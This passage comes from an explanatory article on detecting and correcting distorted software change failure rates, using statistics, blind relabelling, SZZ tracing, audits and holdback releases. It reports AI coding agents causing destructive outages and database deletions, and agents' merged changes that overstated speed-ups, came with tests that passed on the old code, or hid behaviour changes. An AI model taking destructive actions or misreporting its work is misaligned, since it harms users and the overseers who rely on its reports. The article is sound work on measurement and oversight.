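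These accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly set permission can let it go ahead. The disagreement is about which to call the cause. An entry in an OECD database, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), treats the outage as an AI incident, but an AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD says such entries don't represent its official views. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

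A similar dispute followed in March, after outages on Amazon's website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal document, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody deleted that reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. According to the company, an engineering team had made an error, and Amazon's systems had let it spread further than they should have.

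Nolan doesn't report who deleted the reference or why. The deletion could have been an attempt to protect Amazon's AI products, or a correction after engineers looked more closely. Amazon has a commercial interest in the second explanation, but that doesn't make it false. People without such an interest sometimes blame themselves too. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a database belonging to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, after he made a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

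Calling an outage user error doesn't remove it from the overall failure rate, but it can reverse a comparison between agents and people. Suppose agents and people each make 100 deployments. Twelve of the agents' deployments fail, and eight of the people's. The company then decides that three of the agents' failures were really the fault of the engineers who approved them:

| | Failures by agents | Failures by people | Overall failure rate |
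|---|---|---|---|
| Before reclassifying | 12 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 10% |
| After reclassifying | 9 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 10% |

Agents now seem safer than people, even if the company had a defensible reason for each decision. The December outage might not count as a failure for either agents or people. If Kiro deleted the environment without deploying new code, a tool that counts failed deployments could miss the outage.

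### Surveys still link AI to instability

Several of these measures have given results unfavourable to AI, so they can't be distrusted on the grounds that they always favour it. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% decrease in delivery stability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. In 2025 the association with throughput turned positive, but Google Cloud (2025), which runs DORA, said that AI adoption was still negatively associated with stability. Google sells AI coding tools, so it published this finding against its commercial interest.

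These are associations between respondents' own estimates, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. But a respondent usually has little to gain from reporting a low failure rate, so a survey may pick up failures that a company's dashboard misses. The surveys can't show whether the problem grew between 2024 and 2025, because DORA changed how it expressed the results. DORA's lead, Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 effects are relative, in standard deviations from the mean.

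DORA also published a report in 2026 on the financial return from AI. In the report's model, change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). This increase comes from the model, not from a new survey. The post also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%.

The 242% matches a figure from Faros, a vendor that collects data from companies' engineering tools, so the two probably aren't independent. Using two years of data from 22,000 developers, Faros reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. At those companies, at least, recorded failures did rise as AI use grew. Faros also has an interest in alarming figures, because they help to sell measurement tools. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 60% and incidents per pull request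 more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, yet Faros reports a 16.2% rise in its pull request merge rate. The figures may come from different groups of teams or different kinds of average, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

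## How can a distorted failure rate be detected and corrected?

When a recorded failure rate falls, chance is the first explanation to rule out, because most teams have so few failures that their rate would vary a lot even if nothing changed.

### How big a fall could be chance?

If the online shop makes 60 deployments in a month and six fail, its failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%. If the true rate stays at 10%, roughly one month in seven will have three failures or fewer, which puts the recorded rate at 5% or below. Over a year, the shop has more than an 80% chance of at least one such month. One such month is therefore not good evidence that a target announced just before it has worked, or that engineers are hiding failures.

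To distinguish a fall from p₁ to p₂ from chance, the shop needs about this many deployments in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, n is about 430 deployments, so the shop needs seven months of data before the change and seven months after. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 deployments, or more than four years of data, in each period. If failures come in clusters, it needs even more.

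Recovery time can show whether smaller deployments help customers, but it is noisy too. Davidovič's simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, showed that average recovery times are poorly suited to judging a change or following a trend. De Vesine and Luck, of Datadog, also object to raw incident counts, which they say produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives". *Measuring Incident Duration*, a personal analysis, instead treats abandoning such measurements as a mistake, and uses simulation to estimate how many incidents a company needs to reliably detect a change in their length.

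A small team may never have enough deployments to tell from its failure rate alone whether that rate is distorted. But a reviewer can also check other records and read individual tickets.

### Did anything else fall too?

If real failures halve, fewer customers should complain, ask for refunds or see errors in their browsers. Suppose the shop recorded 18 failures and 540 complaints about faults in the quarter before a target was set, then 9 failures and 530 complaints in the next quarter. Some complaints have nothing to do with deployments, so a reviewer wouldn't expect complaints to halve too, but they should have fallen by more than 10. A similar comparison revealed the gap between English hospitals' official waiting times and what patients reported.

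The reviewer should check for innocent explanations. The team may have prevented nine small failures that few customers noticed, or a new complaints form may have made complaining easier. The reviewer should also choose the comparison before looking at the data, because anyone who tries 20 series will probably find one that disagrees with the failure rate by chance.

Knowing who noticed each failure first also helps. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* describes a goal of detecting more than 80% of the company's most serious incidents internally, before the first customer reports them. An incident counts only if an automatic alert linked to it fired by the time the incident was created. This stops people from improving the figure by declaring an incident by hand and attaching a later alert. But the rule doesn't use the time of the first complaint, so if a customer complains at 9:00, an alert fires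 at 9:30 and an incident opens at 9:35, the incident still counts as detected internally. A reviewer would also need the complaint times to use complaints as an independent check.

### Incidents just below the threshold

Under the earlier rule, an incident counts as a failure only if it affects more than 500 customers. Small incidents are usually more common than large ones, so a reviewer should expect slightly more incidents recorded at 401 to 500 customers than at 501 to 600. If there are 18 in the lower band and 4 in the upper one, chance is an unlikely explanation. If incidents were equally likely to land in either band, a split at least that lopsided towards the lower one would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

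But people like round numbers, and an engineer who rounds 530 affected customers down to 500 unintentionally removes an incident from the count. The reviewer should therefore check whether the same pile-up existed before the threshold mattered, and then use the order logs to recalculate how many customers each of the 18 incidents affected.

Failures can also bunch at the target, with a regularity that real failure rates rarely show. A target of 5% allows the shop three failures in 60 deployments a month. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of recording exactly three failures six months in a row would be about one in 7,000.

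When severity is a label such as "high" or "medium", a reviewer can compare two ratings of the same problem, but these often differ even when there is no target. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) compared ratings of 2,455 security flaws reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In 74% of cases, the rating in Mozilla's bug tracker was lower than the one in its own security advisory. Lack of information may explain some of this, since more than 94% of the reports received a priority before Mozilla's security team had assessed the flaw. A gap between early and later ratings is therefore normal, but a gap that widens after managers announce a target is more suspicious.

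### Relabelling a sample blind

The shop can test this more directly by having outsiders reclassify its tickets. The reviewer draws a random sample from before and after the target was set. It must include tickets labeled as routine bugs, planned work and user errors, because hidden failures would be among them. She removes the labels, dates and names, shuffles the tickets, and gives them to two people outside the team, who separately apply the shop's written definition of a failure.

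The comparison between the two periods matters more than the number of errors. Both Herzig and colleagues and *Problems with SZZ and Features* showed that many labels are wrong even in projects where nobody has a target to meet. If relabellers find hidden failures equally often in both periods, the team's labelling probably hasn't changed, even if it is careless.

Relabellers also disagree with each other. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), 35 professional developers judged whether 189 machine-generated repairs were correct, with five developers judging each one. Not counting answers of "unknown", the developers agreed unanimously on 82% of the repairs. Deciding whether an outage needed urgent repair could be easier or harder than judging a patch, so the shop should report how often its own relabellers disagree.

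Blind relabelling can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If someone files a ticket as "performance investigation" and leaves out that customers couldn't pay, outsiders will probably accept the label. Attaching that day's complaints and error logs to each ticket would help.

### Tracing a fix back to its cause

If engineers repair a fault without recording a failure, the repair is still in the code. Researchers use the SZZ algorithm, named after the initials of its three inventors, to find out which change introduced the fault. In its basic form it has four steps:

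1. Find the commits that fix bugs, usually by matching them to reports in a bug tracker.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or modified.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines.
4. Discard implausible candidates, such as most commits made after someone had already reported the bug.

Suppose an engineer fixes the double delivery charge by editing one line, and SZZ traces that line to a commit the shop deployed on Monday. If the shop's records show Monday's deployment as a success, the reviewer has probably found an unrecorded failure.

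The method fails when the repaired lines don't lead back to the cause. If the fault was a missing check for gift cards, the repair might only add lines, which leaves nothing to trace. The cause may also be in a different file. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of fixes to the Linux kernel, 17.5% deleted or modified no lines and another 7.2% were in a different file from the cause, so basic SZZ couldn't trace nearly a quarter of them. The discarding step can also remove the true cause (*Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, 2023). And if the last person to touch a line only reformatted it, SZZ identifies the reformatting as the cause.

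To measure these errors, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) collected fixes whose developers had named the faulty commit in the commit message. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 79 of these cases, after removing the references to the faulty commits from the messages. Precision is the share of blamed commits that were at fault, and recall is the share of faulty commits that the method found.

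| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 28% | 66% |
| SZZ, keeping only the most recent candidate | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Code, free to search the history | 77% | 78% |

If the shop had 12 real failures and these rates held, basic SZZ would find about eight of them and wrongly blame about 20 other changes. Claude Code would find about nine and wrongly blame about three. It took 50 seconds and cost 17 cents per search on average. It usually read the list of earlier commits, then inspected the promising ones, so it could find causes that tracing lines would miss.

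The reference answers contained errors too. Claude Code disagreed with the reference at least once in 22 of the 79 cases. Kondo and colleagues judged that Claude Code was wrong in six of these, the reference was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous. On a cleaned set of 67 cases, Claude Code's precision and recall both rose to about 94%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers looked for errors only in cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the reference.

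In four of the ambiguous cases, an earlier commit contained a dormant bug and a later one triggered it. Lyu and colleagues told their agent to blame the commit that introduced the faulty logic. But change failure rate counts deployments that needed urgent repair, and here that would be the deployment of the later commit. So a reviewer who uses SZZ to correct a failure rate has to blame the later commit in such cases.

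Vague commit messages probably wouldn't defeat the method. When Kondo and colleagues deleted every message, Claude Code needed more steps, but its accuracy barely fell. They didn't test misleading messages, which could do more damage. A team could more easily avoid detection by filing repairs as planned work, because SZZ starts from known bug fixes and the search may never begin. The reviewer should therefore look for repairs among all changes, including those with harmless titles.

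The error rates may not carry over to the shop's own code either. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) uses 279 artificial code histories with known answers to isolate why a method fails, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. These errors are a particular concern when comparing agents with people, because SZZ may wrongly attribute faults to agents more often if they reformat more code.

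### A break on the day of the announcement

The date of a fall in the failure rate can also help explain it, because better tests take weeks to write but engineers can start relabelling incidents immediately. An analyst can test for a sudden change by checking whether the figures depart from their earlier trend on that date, as Ayoup and colleagues did with the DevOps badges.

A sudden fall in the failure rate doesn't prove relabelling, because engineers can also postpone risky deployments as soon as a target takes effect, which causes a real but temporary fall. The analyst should check whether complaints and the number of tickets labelled as routine bugs also changed suddenly at that time. If failures drop and routine bugs rise by a similar amount in the same week, relabelling is a good explanation. The evidence is stronger if several teams received targets on different dates and each team's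 figures changed on its own date.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop sets a 5% target and its failure rate halves, from 43 failures in 430 deployments to 22 in 430. A fall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a reviewer investigates. The number of orders hasn't changed. All the figures are invented.

| | Seven months before | Seven months after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 43 of 430 | 22 of 430 |
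| **Recorded failure rate** | **10%** | **5.1%** |
| Refunds for faulty orders, per 10,000 orders | 43 | 41 |
| Routine bug tickets | 400 | 400 |
| Sampled tickets that relabellers judged to be failures | 4 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Of these, traced to a deployment recorded as a success | 3 | 12 |
| Estimated unrecorded failures | 6 | 24 |
| **Corrected failure rate** | **11.4%** | **10.7%** |

She first checks refunds, which have hardly changed. That casts doubt on the improvement, but a few large failures could account for most of the refunds in both periods, so she needs more evidence.

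Next she has outsiders relabel 200 routine bug tickets from each period. They find four times as many hidden failures after the target was set as before, and this difference is also unlikely to be due to chance.

Finally, she traces the repairs for those 20 tickets. Fifteen lead to a recent deployment that the shop had recorded as a success. The other five lead to old code or can't be traced, so she leaves them out. Because she sampled half of the tickets, she doubles the 3 and the 12, assuming that each ticket represents a separate failed deployment. After this correction, the apparent halving almost disappears. Allowing generously for sampling error, the corrected later rate is between about 8% and 15%.

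She still doesn't know why the labels changed. If the shop introduced a ticket form that week with "bug" as the default label, the change could have happened without anyone trying to hide failures. She can check the form's history and ask the engineers. Whatever the reason, the shop should publish corrected figures for both periods, with the method and the margin of error. If it corrects only the later period, the rate will seem to have risen from 10% to 10.7%, and the team will be blamed for a change in counting.

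### Making the rate harder to distort

The shop can also make the failure rate harder to distort again. There is little direct evidence of how well the following remedies work on software failure rates, and a determined team could exploit a weakness in each.

One way to detect a distorted failure rate is to pair measures that respond differently to the same trick. Rework rate can reveal a switch from reverting to fixing forward, and failure intensity can reveal a deployment count padded with trivial changes. But change failure rate, rework rate and failure intensity can all depend on the same incident labels. An engineer who files an outage as a routine bug and its repair as planned work then improves all three. At least one measure should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on those labels, such as refunds.

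The company can also have someone whose work isn't being judged, such as a customer support employee, decide what counts as a failure using the engineers' evidence. But the engineers would still choose much of that evidence, and could describe an outage so mildly that support agrees it was minor. If the company rewards this person for finding failures, they will probably report too many. When a coding agent wrote the code, another copy of that agent shouldn't classify the failures.

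Random audits take less work than reclassifying every ticket. If 8% of the shop's routine bug tickets are hidden failures, an audit of 20 tickets has about an 81% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 18%. Small audits are therefore better at deterring widespread relabelling than occasional relabelling. The auditor should draw the sample from a stored copy of the tickets, so that nobody can edit them before the audit. The sample should also include customer complaints, because engineers can evade an audit that covers only tickets by not opening them.

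Some measures can be kept out of targets. The shop might judge teams by change failure rate and use refunds only to check it. A company that trains coding agents could likewise keep one measure out of the reward. The measure becomes a less reliable check if people keep acting on it. If the company trains ten versions of an agent and always releases the one with the fewest refunds, it is selecting for low refunds even though no version was trained on them. It may then get agents that produce faults customers don't notice.

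In a holdback release, the shop leaves a random group of customers on the old version for a while and compares the two groups, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's labels. If the new version doubled refunds from 0.4% to 0.8% of orders, the shop would need about 5,900 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A team could still cheat by holding back an unusual group of customers or by ending the comparison on a good day, so someone outside the team should assign the groups and fix the end date in advance. Holdbacks don't suit urgent security fixes, because customers on the old version would remain exposed.

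### Changes that break nothing

All of these methods are meant to detect harm. A change that does nothing useful may cause no complaint, incident or repair, in which case nobody has a reason to revert it.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, selected 30 changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that open-source projects had merged. They rebuilt each project as it was before and after the change. They ran both versions on three sizes of task, 12 times each, alternating between versions so that a busy machine wouldn't favour one of them. A change passed if it made the largest task at least 5% faster by a statistically clear margin and, if it claimed a specific improvement, achieved that too.

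Eighteen of the 30 changes passed, and three made the software faster but by less than claimed. Of the other nine, six showed no significant gain and three made the software slower. Qi and colleagues warn that nine in 30 may overstate the problem, because they chose changes that were practical to rerun, which favoured small, self-contained ones whose gains vanish easily. The inaccurate claims may also have been honest mistakes.

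The tests that came with the changes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where these tests ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't show that the change had achieved anything. Another agent's change, which wasn't among the 30, included a test that required a calculation to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already finished it in about 0.04 milliseconds.

Another change outside the 30 shows how easily such work can go unnoticed. An agent was supposed to make an audio program store its frequency data instead of recalculating it. The agent added a place to store the data but never put anything there, so the program still recalculated the data in the case the change was meant to speed up. The project's owner merged the change after four minutes without a comment. Qi and colleagues don't report how many of the changes they studied were later reverted, but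 a user seems unlikely to complain about this one.

To catch such work, somebody has to check the claim itself. A useful test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. For a claim about speed, the reviewer times both versions on the same task. Someone other than the agent should choose the task, because agents' own measurements can be wrong. The speed-up reported for one rejected change came from a comparison that had used the same version of the code for both the "before" and "after" runs. The change made the program 57 times slower on a demanding task.

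Checking only the claim isn't enough either. Qi and colleagues found that 14 of the 30 merged changes altered the software's behavior in ways the description didn't mention, and ten of those made it fail or give a different result in ordinary use. One change made a lookup 4.8 times faster on a collection of 600 items, but the new code couldn't find an item if the items had been added in descending order. The project later fixed that fault.
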